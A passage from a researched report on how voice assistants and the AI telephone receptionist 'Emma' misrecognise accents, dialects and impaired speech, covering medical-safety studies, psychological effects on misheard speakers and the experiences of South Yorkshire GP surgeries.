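| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 |

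Participants chose a potentially harmful action in 12% of all tasks. These made up 29% of the actions they chose. A later paper, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, gives the 29% as a share of queries, but participants typically made five attempts at a task, so the risk per query was much lower. Alexa led to the fewest potentially harmful actions, mainly because it rarely gave people anything to act on. Siri led to the most, although a smaller share of the actions people chose was potentially harmful with Siri (27%) than with Google Assistant (35%).

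The researchers analysed 44 of the harmful cases in detail, and in 24 of them the participant had begun with a complete and correct question. In one task, an elderly man clutches his chest and falls down. When a participant described this, Siri searched the web for a garbled sentence containing the word "Watertown". The participant then left out the chest pain and asked only what to do "if a guy falls down". They found advice about falls and planned to keep the man still and press on any bleeding, which the judges thought could have been fatal. Harrington's participants also reworded their questions to get an answer, but nobody recorded what they would have done with the answers.

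An assistant that recognised some of the words correctly could still put a participant at risk. A participant taking the opioid OxyContin for chronic back pain asked Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. labelled "chronic back pain", and the participant took this to mean that drinking was safe until then. Participants trusted Siri more than the other assistants, partly because it displayed the words it had recognised, but Bickmore and colleagues concluded that this was not enough to prevent harm.

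The researchers had deliberately chosen hard problems, and the ratings assumed the worst outcome of actions that nobody took. But the study may have understated the danger by admitting only native English speakers. In a pilot, the assistants had failed so often with non-native speakers that the sessions yielded very little data. Ten of the participants were African American, but the paper doesn't compare results by race.

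### Later tests of medicine questions

In most later tests, researchers ask set questions and grade the replies, which makes it easier to separate recognition from the quality of the answer. In 2022, a team at Auckland University of Technology asked the same three assistants 50 questions about medicines and natural remedies. *‘Siri, should I take this pill?’* (2026), an article in the New Zealand nursing magazine Kaitiaki, reports that Siri understood and answered 48 of them, Google Assistant 43 and Alexa 21.

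Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa all failed to recognise "warfarin", a widely used blood thinner. When the researchers changed the wording to "blood thinners", Siri answered all ten questions, Google Assistant nine and Alexa four. A patient reading the name off a packet might not think to rephrase the question. Blood thinners also include other medicines, such as dalteparin, so an answer about blood thinners in general may not be right for warfarin. On ten questions about combining other medicines with supplements, Siri answered eight, Google Assistant five and Alexa none.

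When the assistants did answer, they were mostly accurate by the standard of New Zealand's official guide to medicines. Results were worse on other subjects. In *Voice Assistants as Consultants for Male Patients with Sexual Dysfunction*, Siri recognised 83% of questions, Google Assistant 74% and Alexa 64%, but the researchers rated 57 of the 105 answers as low in quality and only 2 as high. Stanford HAI's *Are Voice Assistants a Reliable Source of Health Information?* (2021) describes a test on cancer screening in which Alexa usually said it did not know. Siri tended to offer web pages without a spoken answer, which is little use to someone who chose a voice assistant because of poor eyesight. Google Assistant's spoken answers gave the right screening age about 64% of the time, and Microsoft Cortana's 45%.

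The same weakness affects questions about benefits. Langston, Charness and Boot (2023), in *CHATGPT, WHAT IS A DEDUCTIBLE?*, tested assistants on the terms and rules of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Google Assistant did significantly worse than people already enrolled.

Newer voice assistants use large language models, which cope better with unusual wording, but their fluent answers can still mislead. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots were no better than Google at guiding members of the public to the right diagnosis or next step. The experiment did not involve smart speakers, and because it was published in February 2026, the models it tested are now out of date.

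These tests compare products or subjects, not speakers of different dialects. A product that recognises "warfarin" when a researcher says it may not recognise it when a patient does. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes testing the whole path from what the patient says to what the patient does. Clinicians would decide in advance which failures are critical, and a good average could not make up for a critical failure. In Hussein's hypothetical example, a follow-up service for Somali-speaking surgical patients would stay out of use if it missed a warning sign. Nobody has yet tried the scheme in practice.

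### Dementia information and recovery after illness

Two later studies asked Black older adults what they would want from a voice assistant designed for them. In *Testing 3 Modalities (Voice Assistant, Chatbot, and Mobile App)*, Bosco, Shojaei and colleagues (2024) had 15 people aged 56 to 80 try three ways of finding information about dementia. With the voice assistant, the participants looked for a specialist who was taking new patients and checked whether brain health helps to prevent Alzheimer's disease.

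Participants wanted the assistant to slow down and repeat itself so they could take notes. They wanted to save what they had learned and share it with their families. They also wanted to know where the information came from, preferably with a phone number for someone they could ask. Several trusted information that came through their church. One woman liked the assistant's voice because it sounded like her own.

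The assistant made no recognition errors, because a researcher listened to participants and chose recorded replies from a laptop. Bosco and colleagues acknowledge that participants therefore didn't need to code-switch, which may have made them view the assistant more favourably. The results suggest what people would value if recognition were no longer a problem.

Green, Polite and colleagues (2025), in *Black Older Adults' Perception of Using Voice Assistants*, explored a home programme for people recovering from serious illness such as cancer. The 26 participants watched videos in groups, and 15 of them later discussed storyboards in which an assistant called Carol helps an older woman with exercise, diet and mood. They liked reminders and Carol's suggestion of exercises in bed when the woman's back hurt. Many saw the programme as useful for someone with no carer, but thought they were too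 active to need it themselves.

The participants worried mostly about control. All of them wanted Carol to ask permission before starting an activity, and many disliked the idea of it "noticing" things about them. They asked who would be liable if its advice injured them, where their data would go, and whether insurance would cover the cost. At least 17 of the 26 had household incomes above $75,000, so their views are weak evidence of how people in neighbourhoods like those in Harrington's study would see the programme. Nobody used a working device, so recognition errors could not affect their opinions.

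Many participants wanted the assistant to reflect Black culture, in its voice or in the audiobooks it offered. Yet several also objected to the Spanish accent of the woman in the videos, and one said she was not speaking clearly enough. Another participant seemed uncomfortable with these comments and urged the group to focus on the technology. A choice of voices might satisfy more people, but it would not affect how well the assistant recognises their speech.

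## What being misheard does to the speaker

Many of the older adults in Harrington's study blamed themselves when the smart speaker failed. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) examined such reactions more closely in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*. For that study, 30 African American adults recorded their experiences with voice technology for two weeks.

### A two-week diary

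The researchers, from Stanford University, Google and the research firm dScout, chose the 30 from 1,865 people who answered a screening survey. All 30 were native English speakers who used voice technology at least a few times a month and already believed that it made errors because of the way they spoke. For five days they logged what they used the technology for and how satisfied they were, recording a short video each time. They then described a bad experience, re-created it on camera and carried out a set task, such as dictating an email to a colleague.

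In a diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, 23 participants felt frustrated when errors occurred, 17 bothered, 16 disappointed, 15 angry and 10 anxious. In one case, Siri rang the wrong person. In another, a dictated message said the opposite of what the sender meant. Mengesha and colleagues point out that people report similar emotions after discrimination. But most people also get frustrated when a machine fails, and no white participants kept a diary for comparison.

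Most participants blamed the technology. Nine said its designers had not equipped it for accents or slang, six said it did not understand how they spoke, and three said it lacked the words or names they used. One said the technology was "made for the standard middle-aged white American". Five blamed their own speech, such as speaking too fast. The paper's discussion nevertheless concludes that participants attributed errors to their race "rather than the system". Their answers better fit the reading that they held the system responsible for failing people who speak as they do.

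Not all participants thought about their race when an error occurred. Six said they had, and six said they had thought about where they were from. The researchers also asked participants whether they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group. Of the 28 who answered, 15 agreed and 9 disagreed.

Nearly all the participants changed how they spoke, and many resented it. Twenty said it bothered them, 10 said it made them angry and 5 said it made them self-conscious. One woman objected to having to "change how I speak and who I am". The researchers selected people who already linked errors to their speech, so the diary shows what that experience is like but not how common it is.

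### The same errors, different effects

In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) tested whether errors affect Black and white people differently by giving both groups the same errors. A microaggression is a brief everyday slight, intended or not, that conveys something hostile or demeaning about a person's race. Being asked to repeat oneself can have this effect when it brings to mind a stereotype that one's group speaks badly. The researchers expected a machine's errors to have the same effect.

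Researchers recruited 54 Black and 54 white people through online adverts in five US cities. All regularly used voice technology, and their average age was 26. On a video call, each participant made 14 requests, three of them for practice. A researcher played prepared replies in a synthetic voice, which participants believed came from a new voice assistant. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to receive five wrong replies (35.7%) and the other half to receive one (7.1%). In the wrong replies, the assistant said it hadn't understood, played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, or set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. The errors did not depend on how participants spoke, and the researchers told them not to repeat a failed request.

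The researchers based the higher rate on Koenecke and colleagues' average word error rate for Black speakers, but applied it to whole replies instead of words. The experiment therefore tests how people react to frequent errors, but does not reproduce how often real assistants fail for Black users.

Afterwards, participants completed standard psychological questionnaires. They rated how strongly they felt each of 60 emotions and how much they agreed with nine statements about self-consciousness, such as "Right now, I am concerned about the way I present myself". Another 10 statements measured their self-esteem, and 16 measured collective self-esteem, meaning how they felt about the social groups they belonged to. Participants also rated the assistant.

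Black participants who received five wrong replies from a voice assistant were more self-conscious than those who received one. They also had less positive moods, lower individual and collective self-esteem, and a lower opinion of the assistant. The researchers had also predicted more negative emotion, especially anxiety, but their summary of the results does not mention it. White participants differed little between the two conditions, except in individual self-esteem. It was also lower after five errors, but the drop was significantly smaller than among Black participants. *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article about the research, says that white people did not have the reaction and does not mention their lower self-esteem.

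Black participants rated the assistant much lower after five errors (an average of 4.46) than after one (5.30), a difference of about 0.96 standard deviations. White participants rated it slightly higher after five errors (5.06) than after one (4.77), but this difference of about 0.35 standard deviations could be due to chance. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.69, based on earlier studies of microaggressions. With about 27 people in each of the four groups, they could easily have missed a smaller effect on white participants.

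Wenzel suggests that Black people react more strongly because they have been misunderstood more often or have more everyday experience of racism, and the effects build up, but the experiment did not test this. The assistant's voice was also modelled on a white American woman's, and a different voice might have produced a different reaction. Participants answered the questionnaires straight after the errors, so their answers cannot show how long the effects lasted.

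If the result holds outside the experiment, comparisons of error rates understate the inequality. Black speakers get more errors, and each error may also affect them more. Equalising the error rates would remove only the first disadvantage.

### Six harms

*Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024) examines what happens after an error. The researchers interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh whose voice assistants often misunderstood them. Each participant described a frustrating failure, drew the assistant as a person and wrote it a love letter or a break-up letter. The researchers also asked participants for better error messages and used these to suggest ways for assistants to take the blame. They identified six harms.

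| Harm | What happens | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Relational harm | An error causes conflict with other people | An assistant entered a man's meetings wrongly in his calendar, and he got the blame for missing them |
| Loss of service or benefit | The user pays the same price for a less useful product | The same man went back to a paper diary |
| Increased labour | The user has to repeat requests, change their speech or do the task by hand | A woman complained of having to "bend over backwards" to make the assistant understand |
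| Identity and cultural harm | The assistant fails to recognise names or words from the user's culture | A woman had to mispronounce her relatives' names in order to ring them |
| Physical endangerment | An error puts someone in danger | A driver could not make the navigation system understand and did not know where to go |
| Emotional harm | An error lowers the user's mood or self-esteem | Failed dictation added to a man's frustration when he was texting bad news |

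Lost benefit and extra labour are forms of quality-of-service harm, and identity harm is close to representational harm. Relational harm is different because it depends on how other people explain the error. One participant's grandmother used Siri to make calls because she found her phone's screen difficult. Siri kept ringing the wrong people, sometimes at night, and her family insisted she was giving the commands incorrectly. When they visited, they found she had been saying them correctly. A receptionist could make the same mistake about a patient who seems to have given the wrong date of birth.

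Some participants also doubted their own speech. One man tried to add Indian spices to his online shopping using their English and Hindi names. When neither worked, he wondered whether he needed "accent training". Two participants had relatives whose regional accents also caused trouble with devices set to Hindi or Korean.

All but one of the participants were under 30, most were students, and many had an Indian background. The researchers recruited only people who had had bad experiences with voice assistants. The interviews therefore show that these harms occur, but not how often, or whether other groups experience them in the same way.

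### Knowing the system is at fault

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) reports a larger survey, which allows some comparison between communities. Liang and Wassink questioned 215 people at four US sites between 2023 and 2025, in person or online. Participants were mostly Black in Atlanta, Black or French Creole on the Gulf Coast, and mostly Native American in Tucson. Those in Miami Beach included Hispanic and Black people with Caribbean backgrounds. The table shows the proportion at each site who reported each problem or response.

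| Site | Participants | Cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion | Self-conscious about speech | Stop using the technology | Ask someone else to operate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | 44% | 17% | 48% | 10% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | 52% | 36% | 36% | 21% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | 63% | 26% | 56% | 37% |
| Tucson | 25 | 72% | 44% | 80% | 36% |
| All sites | 215 | 53% | 27% | 50% | 22% |

Most participants (83%) repeated the request after an error, which was the most common response. More than 70% also slowed down or spoke louder at the three sites that offered these options. Liang and Wassink interpret the figures for those who "stop using" the technology as evidence that people abandon it. But all 215 participants said they used it regularly, and the question was about what they did when it failed, so some may have given up on a single request or product. The survey also excluded people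 who had given up voice technology altogether, so it cannot measure how many do.

More than 80% of participants expected speech recognition to understand them at least 75% of the time. Liang and Wassink call this a high expectation, and suggest that people blame their own speech when products fall short of their marketing. Yet the most common answer was exactly 75%, which allows for one failure in four.

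The longer answers show that people can know a system is at fault and still blame themselves. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said that her first thought was always "what am I doing wrong", even though "it's really not your fault". An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." The study found the most self-blame on the Gulf Coast, where participants were also the least likely to stop using the technology. It does not report how many people at each site blamed themselves, so the link between self-blame and continued use is only suggestive.

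The differences between sites are also uncertain. Tucson had only 25 participants, and some of those in Atlanta came from a conference of Black engineers, who may know more than most people about why such systems fail. The survey included no speakers of mainstream American English, some of whom would presumably also have reported repeating themselves or feeling self-conscious. Three-quarters of participants were willing to provide voice recordings to improve recognition, though one insisted on being paid.

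None of these studies focuses on speech disability. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) argues that people who stammer do similar emotional work when they alter their speech for a machine, and that those who also speak a regional dialect face both barriers.

### Misrecognition as disrespect

Choi and Choi's charge of disrespect applies even when people eventually get what they asked for. They accept that a recogniser has to sort sounds into words and that this sorting is morally neutral in itself. In their view, it becomes wrongful discrimination when the gap in accuracy between groups is systematic and persistent, even if nobody intended to treat anyone as less worthy. Their example is a system that is 95% accurate for standard dialects but only 70% for African American English.

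The argument relies on two points. First, people cannot easily change how they talk, and their speech is often part of their identity. A caller hoarse from a cold may be just as hard to understand, but hoarseness is temporary and carries no stigma. Second, many of the people affected have already suffered because of their speech. Mengesha and colleagues cite research on discrimination against speakers of African American English in schools, courts, hospitals, housing and employment. Choi and Choi borrow the philosopher Deborah Hellman's idea of "compounding injustice", in which a new disadvantage adds to an old one.

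A simpler view is that unequal accuracy matters only when it deprives people of a service. This view is practical because a benefits agency can count missed appointments and stopped payments, then concentrate on the errors that cause them. Its supporters also don't have to explain how software, which has no attitudes, can disrespect anyone.

Choi and Choi imagine two people ordering a pizza by voice, one of whom takes 30 seconds and the other three minutes. Both get their pizza, but the outcome still seems unfair. The example is a good objection to judging harm only by whether requests are completed. It does not show disrespect, however, because a supporter of the simpler view could count the extra time as part of the harm.

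Wenzel's experiment is harder to explain on the simpler view that only lost services matter. The participants needed nothing from the assistant and spent no time repeating failed requests, yet the same errors lowered Black participants' self-esteem more than white participants'. Explaining this result requires counting psychological effects as well as lost time, which is reasonable but means giving up the simpler view.

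The two sides would still disagree about errors that affect nobody. Suppose a clinic's software makes far more errors with one group of patients, but a typist corrects every transcript before anyone uses it. The patients lose nothing and never find out. If only effects matter, they have no complaint, whereas Choi and Choi's argument implies that the gap is still disrespectful. Experiments can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as a wrong.

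The charge of disrespect is most convincing when it concerns people's decisions. For example, a developer might release a product knowing that it is much less accurate for some speakers, or a public agency might buy it without asking how well it works for the people it serves. Choi and Choi criticise such decisions, including whose speech developers collect and whether they disclose differences in accuracy. Their stronger claim, that a persistent gap in accuracy is disrespectful in itself, is harder to defend, because a developer might work hard to collect recordings of a little-recorded dialect and still have a gap.

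The disagreement matters in practice when a service has a good fallback. Suppose a surgery's voice agent immediately passes anyone whose speech it cannot recognise to a receptionist. No patient loses an appointment, so someone concerned only with lost services would be satisfied. Choi and Choi would have reason to object if the same patients had to be passed on every time they rang.

Respect also involves more than accuracy. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that some systems do not support languages such as Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole. Error rates miss this exclusion because there is no transcript to measure. Even an exact transcript can be unwelcome. According to *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026), people who stammer want more control over whether transcripts include their repetitions and hesitations.

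### From consumer devices to public services

Most of the evidence on how errors make people feel comes from studies of phones, smart speakers and dictation software, or from Wenzel's experiment with an imitation assistant. None of these studies measured how people felt after ringing a surgery or a benefits agency.

Of these findings, the coping strategies probably carry over best to public services. Participants of different ages and ethnic groups repeated themselves, slowed down and avoided dialect, and callers have the same reasons to do so. Self-blame probably carries over too, since it appeared in both Harrington's older participants and the younger people in later studies. Callers who blame themselves have little reason to complain, so a surgery that judges its voice agent by the number of complaints could wrongly conclude that it works well.

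The percentages and effect sizes are a poorer guide. Most participants in the later studies were young adults, whereas many people who ring a surgery are older. Patients also ring a surgery far less often than they use their phones, so they have fewer chances to become frustrated, but each call matters more. An error about a prescription may be more upsetting than one about a song, though none of the studies tested this. A service could test it by giving callers a short version of Wenzel's questionnaires and comparing their answers with the errors in their calls. It would also need to contact people who hung up.

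Callers to a public service also have fewer alternatives than people whose phones misunderstand them, who can usually type instead or buy a different phone. A claimant cannot choose another benefits agency, and giving up on the call may mean giving up on the claim. More than a fifth of respondents to Liang and Wassink's survey asked someone else to operate the device. On a call about benefits or health, that could mean telling a relative about a debt or an illness, and the agency might refuse to discuss the case with anyone but the claimant.

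## The AI receptionist "Emma" in South Yorkshire doctors' surgeries

Emma is a voice agent that answers the telephone for doctors' surgeries in England. In 2026 two patient watchdogs in South Yorkshire, Healthwatch Doncaster and Healthwatch Rotherham, reported that it repeatedly failed to understand people with local accents. Some callers went to the surgery in person instead, while others gave up or registered with a different surgery. Some surgeries in the county still use such a system, and others have switched theirs off.

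The company QuantumLoopAI makes Emma, short for Enhanced Medical Management Assistant. Emma answers calls for about a million patients in the UK, according to NDTV, including those of the Conisbrough Group Practice in Doncaster, which introduced it in October 2025. The fullest account of patients' experiences of Emma is Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), which draws on six months of conversations with patients, receptionists and practice managers across South Yorkshire. The report covers Emma "and systems like her" and does not always name the product, so some accounts may concern another company's software.

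### What happens on a call

Emma answers immediately, because the software can take any number of calls at once. It asks why the patient is ringing and lets them answer in their own words rather than choose from a numbered menu. It then asks more questions, usually including the patient's name, date of birth and address, and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next. If the problem is medical, a GP makes the clinical decision.

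The journalist Rory Cellan-Jones describes in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* how staff at the Gordon House surgery in west London handled these requests. Emma asked the same questions as the surgery's online form and recorded the answers. At 8 a.m. the receptionists began working through Emma's inbox instead of answering the telephone. Cellan-Jones watched one read the transcript of a call from a man in his late 70s, decide that he needed to be seen fairly soon, ring him and book an appointment for a couple of days later.

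The receptionist judged the man's urgency from the transcript, so an error in it could have delayed his appointment even though a person made the decision. Staff can easily spot some errors, such as when a patient called Peter appeared in the Gordon House inbox as "Pizza". A wrong date of birth is harder to spot because it looks like any other date. According to Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery*, some patients of a surgery in neighbouring North Lincolnshire reported this mistake.

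Emma also sent requests that were accurate but incomplete. When a Gordon House patient said "I need medication", Emma did not ask which medication. A receptionist then had to phone the patient to find out, which better speech recognition would not have prevented.

### Accents, spelling and speech difficulties

Patients' most common complaint to Healthwatch Doncaster was that Emma did not understand them. They said Emma kept asking them to repeat themselves. One woman could not get her answers across in four separate calls and nearly gave up. A practice manager said the system at her surgery could not process a patient's postcode. Healthwatch Doncaster says it heard about each problem in its report from more than one person and at more than one surgery.

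Healthwatch Rotherham heard similar complaints from local community groups. Its manager, Kym Gleeson, told the BBC that the system could not always identify why people were ringing "due to their broad Yorkshire accent", and that accents vary a lot across South Yorkshire.

These complaints do not show that Yorkshire accents are unusually hard to recognise. Chris Montgomery, a dialect researcher at the University of Sheffield, told ShefNews there was "no clear evidence" that the South Yorkshire accent is, and that sound quality or the way developers train the systems might explain the failures. NatWest tested British accents but put Yorkshire speakers in a mixed group of about 20 people, so its results do not show whether their accents are harder to recognise. Neither watchdog tested Emma on recordings of different accents.

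When Emma cannot recognise a word, it asks the caller to spell it, and it may ask for the phonetic alphabet ("Mike" for M, "November" for N). Healthwatch Doncaster accepts that there is a sound reason for this, because "M" and "N" are easy to confuse on the telephone and a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug. But many people cannot spell the names of their medicines, and few know the phonetic alphabet. Someone who takes amlodipine, a common blood pressure tablet, would have to say "Alpha, Mike, Lima, Oscar, Delta, India, Papa, India, November, Echo".

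Callers with the strongest local accents, or with names uncommon in English, are the most likely to face this request. The check protects patients from speech recognition errors, but it makes the most work for the people the system recognises worst. That extra work is a quality-of-service harm even when they receive the right tablets.

A receptionist can often look up which medicines a patient already takes, so the patient doesn't have to spell the name. The South West Clinical Senate (2026), an NHS advisory body in another part of England, quotes a patient who complained that an AI system could not read individual notes. It also lists medication requests that such systems misunderstood or wrongly changed. Another patient, who has learning difficulties and speech problems, only wanted to order a prescription but expected that the system "won't understand me like a real human".

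Healthwatch Rotherham found that Emma responded poorly to speech impediments as well as accents. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman in South Yorkshire whose stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side. She could hold the handset with only one hand, so she needed the speakerphone, but the system asked her not to use it. This request probably helps the software understand most callers, because a speakerphone picks up more echo and background noise, but it was another obstacle for her. After several attempts to book an appointment, she registered with a different surgery, although NHS rules required the first one to meet her communication needs. That surgery has since withdrawn the system, but The Next Web gives no evidence that it did so because she left.

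Older patients told Healthwatch Doncaster that they could not understand what the system was asking or what they were supposed to say. Several feared that a wrong answer would end the call. One patient said that it "should not be a guessing game" and that "the weakest will fail."

People who ring a surgery may also be too unwell to keep trying. One woman in serious pain rang because the appointment she had booked through an app was a week away, and she needed help sooner. The software failed to make out her answers and repeated itself over and over, which left her in tears. She explained her symptoms, was told to go to A&E (the hospital emergency department), and hung up. Healthwatch Doncaster does not explain how this advice came about. If the software gave it automatically, the call could have changed what she did about her illness before anyone at the surgery had read her request.

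### Complaints are not an error rate

These complaints cannot show how often Emma fails, because the watchdogs had neither the number of failed calls nor the total number of calls. Healthwatch Doncaster points out that people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong, which could make failures look more common than they are. But callers who give up or blame their own speech may never complain. The reports are good evidence that the failures happen at several surgeries, and of what patients do next, but they don't show whether Emma does any better with callers from outside Yorkshire.

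QuantumLoopAI disputes the impression the complaints give. In a statement printed in Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026), the company said it had designed and trained Emma to understand a wide range of accents and dialects. It described feedback from surgeries and patients across the country as "overwhelmingly positive" and said more than 90% of callers had noticed an improvement in service.

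Neither Tech Times UK nor The Next Web explains how the company arrived at its 90% figure. A survey at the end of each call, for example, would miss everyone who had already hung up. Even if the figure is accurate, Emma could fail 5% of callers every time they rang and still please more than 90%.

The company also said that Emma transfers a call to reception when it cannot understand or deal with the request, and that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time. The automatic transfer can work only when the software detects a problem, and it evidently did not detect one when it wrote "Pizza" for "Peter". The surgery decides how many times a caller has to ask for a member of staff before being transferred, so one request may not be enough.

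### Queues at the door

Surgeries expected Emma to reduce the number of people who came in because they could not get through by telephone. One surgery in south-west England told its patients to expect this when it announced the system, according to The Post. In South Yorkshire, Healthwatch Doncaster repeatedly heard that the system had the opposite effect.

At one surgery, patients who could not use Emma began arriving before the doors opened at eight, and they took the same-day appointments while others were still on the telephone answering Emma's questions. By the time the callers reached the front of the queue, no appointments were left, and they accused the people at the door of queue jumping. Patients also became much more aggressive towards the receptionists, who had not chosen the system and could not fix it.

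The surgery responded by no longer taking same-day bookings in person. It meant to make booking fairer, but this removed the only method that had worked for patients who could not manage the telephone. The surgery then called in Healthwatch Doncaster and has since switched Emma off.

The people who lost same-day appointments in this way included callers whose speech Emma had recognised correctly. Recognition errors can cause allocative harm to patients who did not experience them, because all patients are competing for the same few appointments. The errors also shift work from the telephones to the front desk. Other surgeries told Healthwatch Doncaster that their telephones went quiet while the front desk got busier, and that they had to change staff rotas to put more people there.

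Some patients gave up on booking by phone and did not go to the surgery in person either. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a patient's complaint to Healthwatch Rotherham, reported in the Guardian: "I ended up just hanging up and not bothering to try and book". Others changed surgery because they no longer believed they could reach their doctor. They told Healthwatch Doncaster they wanted a human receptionist.

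### Failed calls that count as answered

The reports sent to the woman's surgery count her call as answered because Emma picked up, even though she hung up in tears. None of the surgery's figures show the call as a failure.

When a person answered the phone, the share of calls answered was a fair guide to how many people got through, provided that callers who gave up mostly did so in the queue. Emma removes the queue, so callers who give up now do so after the system has answered. Suppose 100 people ring a surgery and 20 hang up while waiting for a receptionist. The surgery records 80% of calls as answered. It then installs Emma, which answers all 100 calls, but 20 people hang up because it cannot understand them. The surgery now records 100% of calls as answered, although just as many patients have gone without help. If it looked only at calls answered, it would conclude that it had solved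 its problem.

The figures may also be incomplete. Surgeries in England must supply the NHS nationally with data on eight measures of their telephone service, and their telephone company normally does this for them. NHS North East London's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) warns that an AI receptionist usually comes from a different supplier, which may take over the surgery's number or receive calls diverted from it. The surgery and its telephone company may then no longer know how many people are ringing. The statement advises surgeries to find out, before they go ahead, how the new supplier will report the data.

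Healthwatch Doncaster points out that patients who change surgery are also missing from the complaints figures. Satisfaction scores could even rise as the worst-served patients leave, because those who remain are more likely to be able to use the system. In a guide for surgeries, Healthwatch Doncaster asks them to count the callers who give up, which it says almost none of them do now.

### Surgeries that kept the system and surgeries that dropped it

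Most surgeries bring in Emma to help keep their telephone lines and online forms open throughout the working day, as they are required to. Many cannot recruit enough receptionists for a stressful job that pays at or near the minimum wage. Gordon House was taking 350 to 400 calls a day and had lost five of the last six receptionists it recruited. About 25 people rang at exactly 8am, and each call lasted about five minutes. With five receptionists on duty, the last of those callers would have waited 20 minutes, twice the limit that the surgery said the government had set. Emma ended the morning rush, at least at first.

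The surgeries that spoke to Healthwatch Doncaster did not adopt Emma to save money. One practice manager said that she could employ a full-time member of staff for what the system cost, and would personally prefer to. Another surgery told its patients in writing that the system cost more than a receptionist. Neither had cut a reception post. The publicity for a conference session about Emma, *AI-powered reception* (2025), had advertised a cut of up to 80% in the cost of handling calls. Both could be true, because a surgery that spends less staff time on each call may still pay more in total if it keeps all its receptionists and buys the software.

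The table compares Gordon House with the four South Yorkshire surgeries that Healthwatch Doncaster describes in most detail. Healthwatch Doncaster does not name the four surgeries or say which product the Barnsley and Sheffield ones used.

| Surgery | Why it brought the system in | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First surgery to contact Healthwatch Doncaster | Patients' main complaint was that they could not get through | Staff worked hard at running the system properly | Kept |
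| Surgery with queues at the door | It could not recruit or keep receptionists | Patients clashed and became aggressive towards staff | Dropped |
| Barnsley surgery | Not stated | The accent caused problems and staff morale "went through the floor" | Kept |
| Sheffield surgery | Not stated | The system did not work for its patients | Dropped |
| Gordon House, London | Heavy demand and high staff turnover | Transcripts were poor and callers demanded a person | Dropped |

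In the summary of its report, Healthwatch Doncaster concludes that results depended heavily on how well surgeries set up and supported the technology, and that the technology itself was not the main issue. The surgeries with good results had someone to read the transcripts, report mistakes to the supplier, ask for changes and check that they worked. Healthwatch Doncaster thinks this is realistically a full-time job. In surgeries without such a person, patients were still struggling six months later.

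The comparison supports this conclusion but does not prove it, because it covers only a handful of surgeries and their patients differ. A surgery with many young patients might have done well with little effort, and managers may put more work into a system that already shows promise. Gordon House also took more care than most. It spoke to surgeries that had succeeded with Emma, set up a trial number and gave staff plenty of training, yet it still gave notice to end the contract. Cellan-Jones does not say whether anyone there had the continuing job of correcting the system's mistakes.

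If Healthwatch Doncaster is right, the surgeries that most need an automated receptionist are the least able to run one. A surgery that installs Emma because it cannot keep its staff is unlikely to have someone free to supervise the system. The surgery with queues at the door already had this staffing problem before it installed Emma, and the problem remains now that Emma is gone.

The Barnsley surgery has run its system for longer than any other that Healthwatch Doncaster found. Its manager was keen to stop early on, but after six months she said she would do it again. A surgery that judges a system on an early trial might therefore give up on one that would have improved. But patients have to put up with the problems in the meantime, and those who leave in the first few months will not benefit from any improvement.

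Each surgery is an independent business and decides for itself whether to use a system like Emma. The NHS South Yorkshire Integrated Care Board, which plans local health services, cannot require or forbid its use, but is working with Healthwatch on guidance.

### Settings that bring in a person

Surgeries could have changed much of what patients took to be fixed in the system. Many surgeries did not know this and had kept the default settings.

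The most useful of these is the bypass list, also called the VIP list or the vulnerable patients list. Calls from telephone numbers on the list always go straight to a member of staff. Practice managers told Healthwatch Doncaster that it was one of the most valuable things they had. The list especially suits someone whose speech has changed after a stroke, because the telephone system recognises the number and the software does not have to understand the caller. It presumably fails when that person rings from a different telephone, and it helps only people the surgery has identified in advance.

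Hardly any patients know that the list exists. Healthwatch Doncaster dealt with complaints about vulnerable people who were already on it, because nobody had told them or their worried relatives that they were. Some surgeries let patients join only by email or online form, so people who want to avoid a digital system have to use one. Relatives can ask on a patient's behalf.

Surgeries also control transfers to staff. They can set how many times a caller must ask for a person, and some clinicians think once should be enough. They can also choose phrases that trigger an immediate transfer, such as a request for reception or a statement that the surgery asked the patient to ring back. These settings are less reliable than the bypass list for people with unusual speech, because the software must first recognise what the caller says.

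Gordon House's experience shows why a surgery might hesitate to make it easy for callers to get from Emma to a receptionist. Callers there learned how to force Emma to put them through, and the telephone queues built up again. The surgery responded by promoting its online form and the NHS app, so that receptionists would have more time for patients who could not use either.

The system may respond to a call by sending a link, which is no use to people without a smartphone or internet access. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that callers who say so at the start will be put through to a person automatically only if the surgery has set the system up that way. Most surgeries had never thought to check this setting.

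### Emma, human receptionists and relatives

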